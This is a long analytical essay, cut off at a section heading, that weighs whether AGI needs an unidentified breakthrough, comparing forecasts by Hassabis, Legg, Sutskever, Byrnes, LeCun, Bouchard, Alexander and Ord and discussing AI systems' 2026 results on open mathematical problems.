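In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis said AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs". He expected them to close gaps in continual learning, memory and planning, and to make more efficient use of the context window, the material a model can take into account at once. He thought scaling existing ideas probably wouldn't be enough, but he didn't rule it out. He was sure that large models such as Gemini would be a key component of AGI, so he expected the missing ideas to add to current systems rather than replace them.

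In October 2026, Hassabis gave a date of two to three years, which requires fast discoveries. If suitable breakthroughs come at random, on average once every six years, the chance of at least one in two and a half years is 34%, and the chance of at least two is 7%. For an even chance of at least one in that time, breakthroughs would have to come about every three and a half years, and for an even chance of at least two, about every 18 months. Hassabis could still defend the date if he thinks discoveries have sped up, DeepMind is already close to one, or scaling is more likely to be enough than he thought in January.

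The reasons Hassabis has given publicly don't show which of these he believes. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) attributes the earlier date partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs. Isomorphic says its system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, an earlier program for predicting molecular structures, on the hardest cases of molecules binding to proteins. That is impressive, but it is weak evidence about continual learning, which drug-discovery software doesn't need. Hassabis also said he saw difficulties ahead but no insurmountable obstacles, which supports expecting AGI eventually more than it supports expecting it in 2028.

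According to Tom's Guide, he has also acknowledged that he meant some of his language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. He may still believe the date he gave, but it is weaker evidence than a private estimate would be.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, forecasts an easier milestone called "minimal AGI", which he defines as a system that can do the intellectual tasks people can typically do. This excludes feats like inventing general relativity. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* says that in September 2026 he was still comfortable with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. In late November he gave a provisional 65% chance of it before 2028, according to Digg.

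Legg has forecast AGI for roughly the same date for well over a decade. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that, after reading Kurzweil around 2001, he concluded that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. Algorithms that could use them would become increasingly valuable, so people would probably find some. He was expecting an unidentified breakthrough, and deep learning turned out to be one. In the same interview, he said that current models lacked a kind of memory for particular recent events, but that he saw clear ways forward on most of their weaknesses and no big obstacles. His forecast therefore depends much less on a further breakthrough now than it did in 2001.

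Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, thinks AI has moved from an "age of scaling", when adding data and chips was enough, to an "age of research", when progress depends on new ideas. He now runs Safe Superintelligence, which had released no product as of July 2026, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026). In November 2025 he told Patel that models generalise far worse than people do, meaning that they apply less of what they learn to new situations. He expected a system that learns as well as a human to arrive in five to 20 years.

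Sutskever said in that interview that he had ideas about the problem but could not discuss them freely. By July 2026 he said he had research worth scaling up, and Nvidia invested after getting what the companies called rare access to the research. In August, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) reported that a first product might be close. The investment is some evidence that he has a promising method, since Nvidia saw research that outsiders could not. But Nvidia sells the chips that his company will use, so it could profit even if the method fails.

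### A different paradigm

Steven Byrnes doubts that LLMs will ever become AGI, but expects AGI anyway. In 2025 he set out an argument that relies heavily on the human brain:

1. People can found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of revenue a year without help from any other intelligent being. LLMs can't, and in his view never will.
2. Since people can do it, some algorithm can.
3. That algorithm is fairly simple. The outer layer of the brain, the cortex, consists of about 100 million similar units, and the design has to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes that also describes the rest of the body.
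4. Nobody knows how the cortex works, and its many theorists contradict each other. The algorithm is therefore still waiting for somebody to discover it.
5. Somebody will probably find it within five to 25 years.
6. Once it does anything impressive, it will need at most about 30 person-years of further work to far surpass humans, and little computing power.

The brain, as an existence proof, supports the second step very well, the third less well and the dates in the fifth not at all. Byrnes offers those dates as a rough guess and stresses that nobody knows. He points out that deep learning was still a marginal field in 2012, and that GPT-4 came five years after the first LLMs. Those cases show that a paradigm can rise quickly once somebody has found it, but finding it may take a long time.

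Byrnes mostly assumes the first step, though he does say that LLMs get nearly all their power from imitating human text, so he expects them to have trouble going far beyond existing human knowledge. In autumn 2026, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which counts against this view because no human text contained a proof to imitate. Byrnes could reply that mathematics is unusually well suited to trial-and-error training, because a computer can check a proof in a way that nobody can check a business plan.

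Readers objected to the third step of his argument for several reasons. One thought it incoherent to infer a simple core of intelligence from the brain, which is messier than an LLM. Another suspected that parts of the brain's algorithm form during development and are not written in the genes. A third cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already revealed much of how the cortex works. If so, the missing parts may lie elsewhere in the brain, and AGI might be an LLM with some additions, much as Hassabis expects. Readers also disputed Byrnes's estimate that AGI could run on a single gaming graphics card. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing even one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, far more than such a card holds.

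Byrnes considered the objection that if a much better paradigm existed, somebody would have found it by now. He conceded that valuable technologies are rarely overdue in this way, but named a few that were, such as suitcases with wheels. He also asked why nobody had yet proved the Riemann hypothesis, despite a million-dollar prize, and answered that it was probably just hard. In his view, a long failure doesn't show that a solution is out of reach.

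Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, also rejects LLMs as the route to AGI, but he proposes a specific replacement. He wants machines to build a *world model*, an internal model of how things behave, mainly by watching video. The machine predicts an abstract summary of what will happen, such as that a cup will fall, rather than every pixel of the next image. It then plans by predicting the results of different actions and choosing the best. LeCun published this design in 2022. In January 2025 he predicted that a new paradigm would take over within three to five years, and at the end of that year he left Meta to found a company to develop his design.

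LeCun's breakthrough is therefore partly identified. Researchers have built early versions of his design, so it is closer to the prototypes in the IEA's climate scenarios than to Byrnes's unknown algorithm. Nobody knows whether the design can produce human-level abilities, or whether that will take further ideas LeCun doesn't have.

Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, made what he called a bear case for LLMs in March 2025. He expected reinforcement learning to make them reliable at fixed tasks but not outside them, and expected little progress where answers are hard to check. He thought AGI would follow a breakthrough, probably in the 2030s. He based his guess of five to 15 years on the number and size of the ideas that seemed to be missing. He could not say whether the breakthrough would be a slight change to LLMs or something completely new.

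Ruthenis argued that technology often advances in jumps, since nobody invented the aeroplane by gradually improving carriages. One critic replied by citing a public contest in which programmers used 21 separate innovations to cut the time needed to train a small LLM 15-fold. On that view, AGI could come from many small steps rather than a single breakthrough. Ruthenis had also said that he didn't know what would follow if AI solved mathematics. The proofs of 2026 therefore do not refute his forecast, but they concern the area where he was least confident in it.

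Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another safety researcher, thinks AGI still needs difficult original work on how intelligence functions. He points to people's ability to form deep new concepts from little evidence. To test a model for this ability, he suggested training it on text with everything about angular momentum removed, then seeing whether it could learn to use the idea from a few examples. He later called the example confused, because it was unclear which related ideas to remove as well. He would think AGI was much closer if a model produced new concepts as good as a human scientist's, and as often.

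Benson-Tilsen also warns against inferring understanding from impressive output. For example, search engines suddenly let computers produce excellent poems within seconds, but people had written those poems. His critics reply that evolution produced intelligence without any theory of it, and that most new concepts are combinations of old ones. Benson-Tilsen agrees that AGI is possible and that one more insight might be enough. But he thought AGI was more likely to arrive in 2037 than in 2027, partly because researchers might return to the basic questions if scaling stalled.

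### The breakthrough as one step of ten

Forecasters who expect a missing idea seldom estimate the chance of finding it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did so in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They gave people a 60% chance of inventing the necessary algorithms by 2043, explaining that nobody knew how to do it but progress was promising and effort was accelerating. If that succeeded, they gave a 40% chance of also inventing a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do. The chance of both inventions was therefore 24%.

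Their final answer was much lower because they required AGI to do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour, including physical work. This added eight more steps:

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Running AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| People build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Industry produces enough chips and electricity | 46% |
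| Regulation does not stop it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not stop it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not stop it | 90% |
| A severe depression does not stop it | 95% |

Multiplying all ten probabilities gives 0.4%. If the algorithms were certain to arrive, the result would rise only to about 0.7%, and if both inventions were certain, to about 1.7%. The low estimate therefore comes mostly from cost, manufacturing and possible disruption, rather than from the unidentified breakthroughs. A forecaster with a less demanding definition of AGI could drop several of these steps.

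For ten steps to have an even chance of all succeeding, each needs a probability of about 93%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They defend their answer by saying that their steps allow for different routes to AGI, and that they estimated each step's probability assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

The second condition is hard to meet. Suppose AI is equally likely to be relatively easy, in which case each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, or hard, in which case each has a 25% chance. Each step then has a 60% chance overall. Someone who multiplies ten 60% chances gets 0.6%, but the correct answer is about 30%, because success at the early steps shows that AI is probably easy. Similarly, better algorithms could both make AGI cheaper to run and reduce the number of chips it needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders adjusted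 for such links, but a reader can reasonably doubt whether they adjusted enough.

### Agreement that something is missing

In a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Most of the 475 respondents were academics, so the figure may not represent researchers at the companies that do most of the scaling. The respondents also answered before much of the progress that Todd describes.

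The survey's phrase "current AI approaches" is vague because it might or might not include new ways of training LLMs. The survey is evidence that many researchers think something is missing, but it can't show how much is missing or when they expect somebody to find it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor illustrate this uncertainty with what they call the *ladder of generality*. With each rung, people need less effort to get a computer to do a new task. Programmable computers removed the need to build a machine for every task. Machine learning let people supply examples instead of writing detailed rules, and with LLMs a written request is often enough. Nobody knows how many rungs remain. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI's pioneers thought they were close to the top once they had programmable computers, and that what looks like one remaining step may turn out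 to be several.

Past mistakes about how close AGI was don't show that today's researchers are as far from it as their predecessors were, because each advance has reduced the number still needed. But Hassabis and Ruthenis may underestimate how many ideas are missing. Both base their estimates on the failings they can see in current systems, and a system that overcame those failings might reveal others.

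### If no breakthrough came

A forecast's dependence on unidentified breakthroughs becomes clear if one imagines that none arrives, while researchers go on scaling and refining the methods they have:

| Forecaster | Expected date | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | Significant chance of AGI by 2030 | Survives if current methods are enough |
| Cotra's model, with corrected figures | About 2030 | Survives if enough small improvements continue |
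| Legg | 65% for minimal AGI before 2028 | Mostly survives, since he sees no big obstacles |
| Hassabis | 2028 or 2029 | Fails unless scaling is enough, which he doubted in January |
| LeCun | New paradigm by about 2030 | Survives only if his existing design works |
| Sutskever | Five to 20 years from 2025 | Fails, unless he already has the idea |
| Ruthenis | Five to 15 years from 2025 | Fails |
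| Byrnes | Five to 25 years from 2025 | Fails |
| Benson-Tilsen | More likely in 2037 than in 2027 | Fails |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 0.4% by 2043 | Falls to zero |

The forecasts that depend most on an unknown discovery tend to be the later ones, from people who doubt LLMs. The main exception is Hassabis, who expects a discovery but gives an early date.

A forecaster who is unsure whether anything is missing would lose only part of the probability they assign to AGI. In the earlier illustration, the chance of AGI within six years would fall from 56% to 30%.

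People may also disagree afterwards about whether a breakthrough happened. In 2024 AI companies began training LLMs to reason at length before answering, which greatly improved their performance on hard problems. Astral Codex Ten treats this as a change in the existing trend, too small to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. But someone who predicted in 2023 that LLMs needed a new idea to reason could claim it was the missing breakthrough. If a similar change to LLMs led to AGI, Todd and Ruthenis could both say they were right, unless they had agreed beforehand on how large a change would count as a breakthrough.

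## If AGI needs a new paradigm, must it be far away?

Some sceptics argue that LLMs cannot become AGI and that nobody knows what will replace them, so AGI must be a long way off. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. Bouchard had defended that figure a month earlier in an online debate with Steven Byrnes. Byrnes also doubts that LLMs will ever become AGI, so they mostly argued about how quickly something else might.

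### A debate about seven years

Bouchard thought AGI was less likely to arrive by 2032 than Jill Stein, a minor-party candidate, was to win the US presidency in 2028. This confidence came partly from a demanding definition of AGI, which required a system to learn from as few examples as a person does, work as reliably, cope as well with new problems and have ideas at least as original. Bouchard expected a paradigm better than LLMs to arrive eventually, but said there was "no telling how long" it would take to discover. Bouchard also thought that even if somebody discovered it soon, seven years would almost certainly be too short to turn it into AGI.

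Byrnes asked Bouchard to imagine being told in 2018 that a paradigm known from a paper or two would attract hundreds of billions of dollars within seven years. It would also produce systems that could pass PhD exams in every field and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. At the time, the best AI could not pass a science test for 13-year-olds. Almost anyone would have called the prediction absurd, yet LLMs had done all this by 2025. Byrnes concluded that Bouchard should allow for a wide range of development times.

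Bouchard answered that LLMs were still not AGI after those seven years. Most people who think LLMs will become AGI expect it to take another two to seven years, for a total of nine to 14. If LLMs never become AGI, their history shows that a new paradigm can advance a lot in seven years, but it doesn't show that one can reach AGI in that time.

Byrnes objected that this defended only the claim that development might take longer than seven years. In Byrnes's view, Bouchard needed to show that it almost certainly would, and had given no reason to believe so. Byrnes started from odds of about 50–50, since some things in AI take less than seven years and others take more.

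Bouchard then admitted to relying on intuition, and offered some slower examples:

| Start | Finish | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors (1970) | AlexNet (2012) | 42 |
| The first mathematical model of a network of neurons (1943) | AlphaGo's defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol (2016) | 73 |
| Yann LeCun's design for machines that learn a world model (2022) | Human-level AI, by LeCun's own estimate in 2024 | At least 12 |

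Byrnes replied that these estimates use too early a starting point. Researchers may work on an idea for decades before anyone else notices it, and somebody may already have spent decades on the right one. He thought the relevant period ran from the last obscure paper to AGI. He also mentioned Wilbur Wright, who guessed that powered flight was 50 years away and achieved it about two years later.

Bouchard also appealed to David Deutsch's point that predicting the content of new science amounts to creating it. On this view, guessing at probabilities for new science is almost pointless.

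### Why ignorance doesn't justify 0.1%

Byrnes's argument was stronger. If nobody can tell how long a discovery will take, nobody can be 99.9% sure that it won't come soon. Suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody has already found the right paradigm or is about to, and a 5% chance of turning it into AGI by 2032 if so. The chance of AGI by this route is then 1%, ten times Bouchard's limit. To get below 0.1% with the same 20%, the chance of developing the paradigm in time would have to be under 0.5%. Bouchard called the chance that somebody had already conceived the right paradigm basically unknowable, but that doesn't justify treating it as close to zero.

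The historical examples are also far too few to support a figure as low as 0.1%. Backpropagation and the model of neurons both took longer than seven years, but under Laplace's rule of succession, two such cases still leave a 25% chance that the next paradigm will take less time than that. It would take about a thousand such cases to bring the chance down to 0.1%. The rule is crude, and none of the examples ended in AGI, so the full development times must be longer than those in the table. But a better method would have to lower the estimate 250-fold to reach 0.1%. Part of the delay after 1970 was also due to hardware. AlexNet ran on fast graphics chips that did not exist when researchers first worked out backpropagation, but anyone who found a new paradigm today could use such chips immediately.

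Deutsch's point doesn't support Bouchard either, because it concerns what a discovery will contain, not how likely it is. If it made estimating the probability of new science pointless, an estimate of "under 0.1%" would be as pointless as one of "50%".

Byrnes's 50–50 is not well supported either. Someone equally ignorant about whether development takes more or less than 14 years could also answer 50–50, and together the two answers would leave no chance that it takes between seven and 14. Ignorance is a reason to avoid extreme probabilities, but it doesn't determine which moderate probability is right. Byrnes said he would not have bothered to reply if Bouchard had written "under 20%".

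Bouchard's figure also requires near certainty that LLMs themselves won't become AGI by 2032. Most respondents to the AAAI survey doubted that scaling would be enough, but people can doubt that something will happen and still give it a much higher chance than one in a thousand.

### Tests that LLMs have since passed

Some of Bouchard's evidence against LLMs is now out of date. In October 2025 Bouchard cited ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that involve working out a rule from a few grids of coloured squares. Bouchard said that people solved nearly all of them and the best AI systems scored under 30%, so a judge could always use them to tell an LLM from a person. The human figure was too high, since ordinary people average 60% according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, although each puzzle had been solved by at least two people. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra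 scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Bouchard also said that LLMs had never had a useful new idea in any field. When another participant predicted that LLMs would soon combine published results into new proofs, Bouchard agreed that this would count. AI systems did much more than that in 2026. One from OpenAI solved the Erdős unit-distance problem, an open question in geometry, and Levent Alpöge later proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

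A third argument was that LLMs were bad at carrying out tasks on a computer and would not improve quickly, because no collection of examples of such tasks is as large as the internet's stock of text. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI agents often complete very large software projects whose results a computer can easily check. It predicts that by the end of 2026 agents will succeed half the time on projects of this kind that would take a person years, provided the work needs few new ideas. For agents to succeed 90% of the time, the projects would have to be short enough for a person to finish in hours or days.

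Bouchard's doubts about reliability have therefore held up better than the doubts about agents. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* treats the gap between tidy and messy tasks as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. Some of the best attempts to measure that gap are odd experiments, including a real café and a real shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

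All this makes it more likely that LLMs will be enough to reach AGI, but it doesn't help much in estimating how soon someone would find a replacement if they aren't.

### Alexander's estimate of the wait

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, Scott Alexander tries to estimate that wait. He asks how different from an LLM an AGI would have to be, and compares AI systems to species on a family tree. Today's chatbots share a recent ancestor, while AGI might share only a distant one with them. He lists these landmarks on the way to LLMs:

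- neural networks in the 1950s
- the multi-layer perceptron, a network with several layers of units, in 1967
- modern deep learning in 2010
- the *transformer*, the network design used in LLMs, in 2017
- chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022
- models that reason at length before answering in 2024

Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. Sceptics such as LeCun and Gary Marcus usually think researchers took a wrong turn at the transformer. AGI would then need an advance about as big as the transformer or, at most, as big as deep learning. Alexander applies Lindy's law to the time since each:

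| Size of the advance needed | Wait so far | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As big as the transformer | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| As big as deep learning | 16 years | About 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander points out that people who think LLMs are enough also expect AGI to take about three to five years. A sceptic therefore can't dismiss AGI as a problem for the distant future. The last column, which he doesn't give, follows from the same law but supports the sceptic more, since it shows a 25% chance that the wait will be longer than 27 or 48 years.

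Alexander considers whether researchers have already made the easy discoveries. He replies that growing fields usually add enough researchers to keep the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has grown exceptionally fast. He expects Lindy's law to overestimate the wait.

### Which past advances count?

Alexander chose his list knowing which ideas had led to LLMs. His readers noticed that it omits backpropagation, though neural networks became useful only after backpropagation caught on in the 1980s. The list also omits support vector machines and random forests, which were once very popular in machine learning but did not lead to LLMs. Other readers considered the transformer a clever improvement on earlier networks for processing language, not a new paradigm. If they are right, the last new paradigm was deep learning and the median wait is 16 years.

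A forecast based on the average rate of advances, instead of the time since the last one, also depends on which advances are counted. Counting only deep learning and the transformer in the 59 years since 1967 gives a 10% chance of another advance within three years. Counting only the transformer in the 16 years since 2010 gives 17%, and adding the advances of 2022 and 2024 raises this to 43%. Alexander's 25% is within this range, as are many other figures.

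One reader applied the law to earlier dates. In 2007, 40 years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given a median wait of another 40 years and a 7% chance of an advance within three. On Alexander's dates, deep learning arrived three years later. In 2011 the law would have predicted the next paradigm within about a year, but it took six. Defenders replied that the law is meant for someone who knows nothing except how long the wait has been, and that its errors should balance out over many cases. But AI forecasters also know how many researchers are looking, what they have tried and how much money they have, and should adjust the 25% accordingly.

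### Is one new paradigm enough?

Alexander's calculation gives the chance of an advance of a certain size, but that advance may not be the one AGI needs. For example, a new way of generating video might be as revolutionary as the transformer without improving continual learning.

AGI may also need more than one breakthrough. Bouchard has listed six unsolved problems: planning tasks that contain smaller tasks, continual learning, learning from video, learning from few examples, coping with unfamiliar situations, and reliability. If breakthroughs arrive at random at a rate that gives a 25% chance of at least one in three years, the chance of at least two in that time is only about 3%. But one breakthrough might solve several of the six problems, just as LLMs turned out to be good at translation, summarising and programming, which researchers had once treated as separate problems.

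### From idea to working system

Researchers still have to develop a new paradigm after they find it. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander says most of that time went on scaling up. AI companies now have enormous data centres, so he expects that any company willing to bet on a new paradigm could quickly train a model the size of a human brain.

A reader replied that OpenAI's researchers had also spent those years on experiments, many of which had to wait for the results of earlier ones. The reader thought the researchers would have needed at least a couple of years even with today's computers. ChatGPT is also an arbitrary endpoint. Google was using a transformer in its search engine before ChatGPT existed, and anyone who thinks LLMs can't become AGI must say that the transformer still hasn't led to AGI after nine years.

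Development time makes a large difference to a forecast with a deadline. A forecast made in 2026 about AGI by 2032 covers six years. If development takes two years, researchers have four years to find the paradigm, and Lindy's law gives them a 31% chance, based on the nine years since the transformer. If development takes five years, they have one year and a 10% chance. If only one new paradigm in five would lead to AGI, these figures fall to 6% and 2%. They are rough, but they show how someone could think AGI by 2032 is unlikely and still put its probability well above 0.1%.

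Byrnes expects development to be faster than it was for LLMs because researchers now have more computing power, better software and many more engineers who know how to run large training projects. Another participant in the debate objected that people had built all this for the current paradigm, and a different one might have different bottlenecks. Byrnes answered that software that companies developed for "big data" in the early 2010s had later helped deep learning. Bouchard accepted that general-purpose tools would carry over but doubted that deep-learning software would.

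How much carries over from LLMs depends on the new paradigm. LeCun's design uses deep learning, so it could run on much the same chips and software. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that the brain works very differently, with signals constantly looping back, and that chips designed for LLMs might run a brain-like system badly. Data could be a bigger problem, because a machine that learns by handling objects would need records of touch and movement, which nobody has collected on the scale of the internet's text.

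Researchers also need money to develop an unpopular idea. Bouchard mentioned a common estimate that the brain does about as much computing as one of the world's three fastest supercomputers. If AGI needs that much, few researchers with unusual ideas could afford to test them. Byrnes thinks the brain needs much less computing than today's LLMs, and published estimates differ so widely that neither of them can be confident. Bouchard also said that unusual ideas struggle to get funding. But one of Alexander's readers noted that LeCun, Ilya Sutskever and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, had each raised more than a billion dollars for companies pursuing alternatives to LLMs.

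### Would a new paradigm start where LLMs stop?

Alexander's boldest claim is that AI may keep improving at its present rate even if LLMs fail. He argues that the leading companies have little reason to risk money on anything else while scaling works. If it stops working, they will spend a few months trying existing proposals, one will succeed, and progress will continue from the point LLMs had reached. A forecaster could then extend the current trend without knowing which paradigm will sustain it.

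The same reasoning worked for Moore's law, which survived several changes of manufacturing method, but failed for processor speed. One recent case supports Alexander: scaling seemed to stall briefly in 2024, and then progress resumed with models that reason before answering. But that change built on LLMs, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if researchers had to replace them.

A reader asked why a new paradigm should appear just when the old one runs out, and be just good enough to keep the trend going. New ideas range from interesting but useless to far better than anything before. The reader also asked why, if this always happens, Alexander's list has a 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010. Alexander cited earlier arguments that the right ideas tend to appear once there is enough computing power for them. The reader found little support for this in those discussions, and noted that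 researchers could apparently have adopted backpropagation at least a decade before they did.

A new paradigm could also start well behind LLMs. Another reader expected it to spend years in universities first, reaching the level of an early LLM such as GPT-2 before companies took an interest. Meanwhile, investors might lose faith in AI and cut spending. Alexander thinks demand for existing models would limit the damage from a short pause, but agrees that a pause of several years would be bad for the economy.

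The trend therefore may not predict what would happen after LLMs failed. Alexander's more modest conclusion is better supported, because it requires only a reasonable chance that the replacement comes soon.

### Broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that people should have *broad* timelines for AI, spread over many years, rather than short or long ones. He was forecasting AI that would double the pace of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His median date was 2038, and he gave an 80% chance that such AI would arrive between three and 100 years after he wrote.

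His first reason is that well-informed people disagree. Anyone who gives a narrow range has to assume that experts whose forecasts fall outside it are very unlikely to be right. Expert opinion has also been unstable. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how forecasts of short timelines became popular after the first reasoning models, lost support during 2025 and returned in early 2026, when many experts suddenly predicted that AI would soon improve itself explosively.

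Ord's second reason is that individual forecasters are often less certain than they sound. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress. He considered 2028 the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at almost all intellectual tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050.

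Two equally broad forecasts can have different medians, such as 2030 and 2060, and disagreement among experts doesn't show which is better. Someone convinced that AGI needs a new paradigm has reason to choose later dates than Ord, but also a wider range, because they don't know how long it will take to find one. They would need another reason to rule out AGI in the next seven years.

Ord warns that uncertainty about the date doesn't justify picking a favourite. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year shouldn't plan as if it won't. Governments also can't wait until they are certain, because by then it may be too late to do much. Ord wants them to do more to prepare for AI arriving early, when they would be least ready.

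He gives different advice to people already working on AI safety, who he thinks may be neglecting the later dates. If such AI arrives in 2035 or later, other companies may lead the field, other politicians will hold office, and the public may feel very differently about AI, so plans that depend on today's circumstances could fail. Long projects such as training researchers or founding a new field would also have time to produce results.

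One reply to Ord argued that most people should still concentrate on early dates because an early arrival would be more dangerous, its circumstances are easier to predict, and work done for it would usually remain useful if AI came later. Ord addresses the worry about running out of time by calculating how much value a project would lose. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives a one-in-five chance that AI of this kind arrives first, so writing one keeps about 80% of its expected value.

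## Can AI systems be counted on to find the missing breakthrough?

Estimates of how long a new paradigm will take usually assume that people will do the searching. Many forecasters now expect AI systems to do it. On this view, LLMs don't have to become AGI themselves, because they only have to discover what it needs:

1. Today's AI lacks something that AGI requires, and nobody knows how to supply it.
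2. AI systems will soon be able to carry out AI research without human help.
3. Companies will run huge numbers of these systems, so research will go much faster.
4. The systems will therefore find the missing idea by a certain date.

The unidentified breakthrough is the "something" in the first step, and the fourth step assumes that AI will find it. The second step may depend on another breakthrough. Suppose AI systems can't do research on their own because they can't learn from months of experience. They would then need continual learning to discover continual learning, so people would have to discover it first. The argument avoids this circularity only if a system can do good research while lacking something AGI requires. That is possible, since researchers can build things with abilities they lack themselves, as people did when they designed the first aeroplanes.

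AI companies call it *recursive self-improvement* when AI systems design and build their own successors. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60% chance that a system will be able to do this without human involvement by the end of 2028 (*What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?*, Faster, Please!). OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction (*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, Help Net Security, 2026).

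A system could build a successor without finding the missing idea, for example by applying known methods more efficiently. If Clark's 60% estimate is right, and such systems would have a 50% chance of finding the idea by 2031, the overall chance that they find it by then is 30%.

On the other hand, AI systems could find one missing idea without an explosion of progress, as ordinary researchers sometimes do. This could happen even if the writer Ramez Naam is right to doubt that AI will race ahead to superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, Naam estimates that the feedback from AI to better AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

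### Mathematics in 2026

The best evidence that AI can find ideas nobody has had comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of them had been resolved, whether by people or AI systems. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. The previous annual record was four, and the total for 1992 to 2025 was below 32. Ranking by mentions prevents anyone from picking problems because AI solved them, although a newly solved problem may attract extra mentions.

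Lists of solved problems can also grow because people notice old solutions. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" on a website that tracks them, but Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that some had been solved years earlier. Overlooked solutions can't explain the recent wave, which includes problems as closely watched as the Riemann hypothesis.

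A count of successes is more informative alongside the number of attempts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 major open problems before the company's release of 6 October and produced results on 372. It fully solved 63% of those, or about 234, which is roughly 6% of the problems it tried. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

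Counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching through cases, are a minority of AI results. They made up 21% of the results in OpenAI's release. djbinder found that they made up about a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

In November 2026 Claude proved Valiant's hypothesis, which had been open since 1979. The hypothesis compares two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. The *determinant* adds some products of the entries and subtracts others, and it is quick to calculate even for large grids. The *permanent* adds all the same products. According to the hypothesis, the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

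Claude also wrote the 70-page paper. The computer scientist Amnon Shashua said in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* that no human mathematician would have thought to use the tools Claude chose. Nobody can test this claim, and Shashua runs a company that sells AI of this kind. But the central idea came from Claude, and for 47 years no person had found one that worked.

Other results combined existing ideas. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer describes finding it in OpenAI's "deeply creative solutions" to two very different problems. If the missing idea for AGI is an existing trick that nobody has thought to apply, AI systems trained on so much of the literature are well placed to find it.

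Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls such results an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics, but an existence proof doesn't establish when a breakthrough will come.

### What happened to the base rate

AI Impacts' rate for famous conjectures, about 0.6% a year, implies 0.3 solutions among 100 problems in six months. The actual number was about a hundred times as high. The rate had described the past fairly well, though, since it implies about 18 solutions over the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, which fits djbinder's count.

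A base rate describes the process that produced it. The 0.6% base rate came from a limited number of mathematicians, who could each work on only a few problems and often gave up on one after years without progress. A company that can put 4,000 problems to a model has changed both the number and the kind of attempts. More data on how long conjectures used to stay open would have made the old rate more precise, but it would not have improved the forecast.

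The new rate deserves the same suspicion. If 32% of the open problems were solved every six months, about 22 of the remaining 68 would be solved by June 2027. But the rate could drop because the first 32 probably included many of the easiest problems for AI, or rise because the models are improving. Six months of data from a single wave can't show which effect is larger.

A forecast of AGI depends on the rate of breakthroughs in AI, and mathematics provides only indirect evidence of that rate. The earlier illustration assumed one breakthrough every six years. Multiplying that rate by a hundred would be justified only if AI were as good at AI research as it is at mathematics.

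### Tests of AI research

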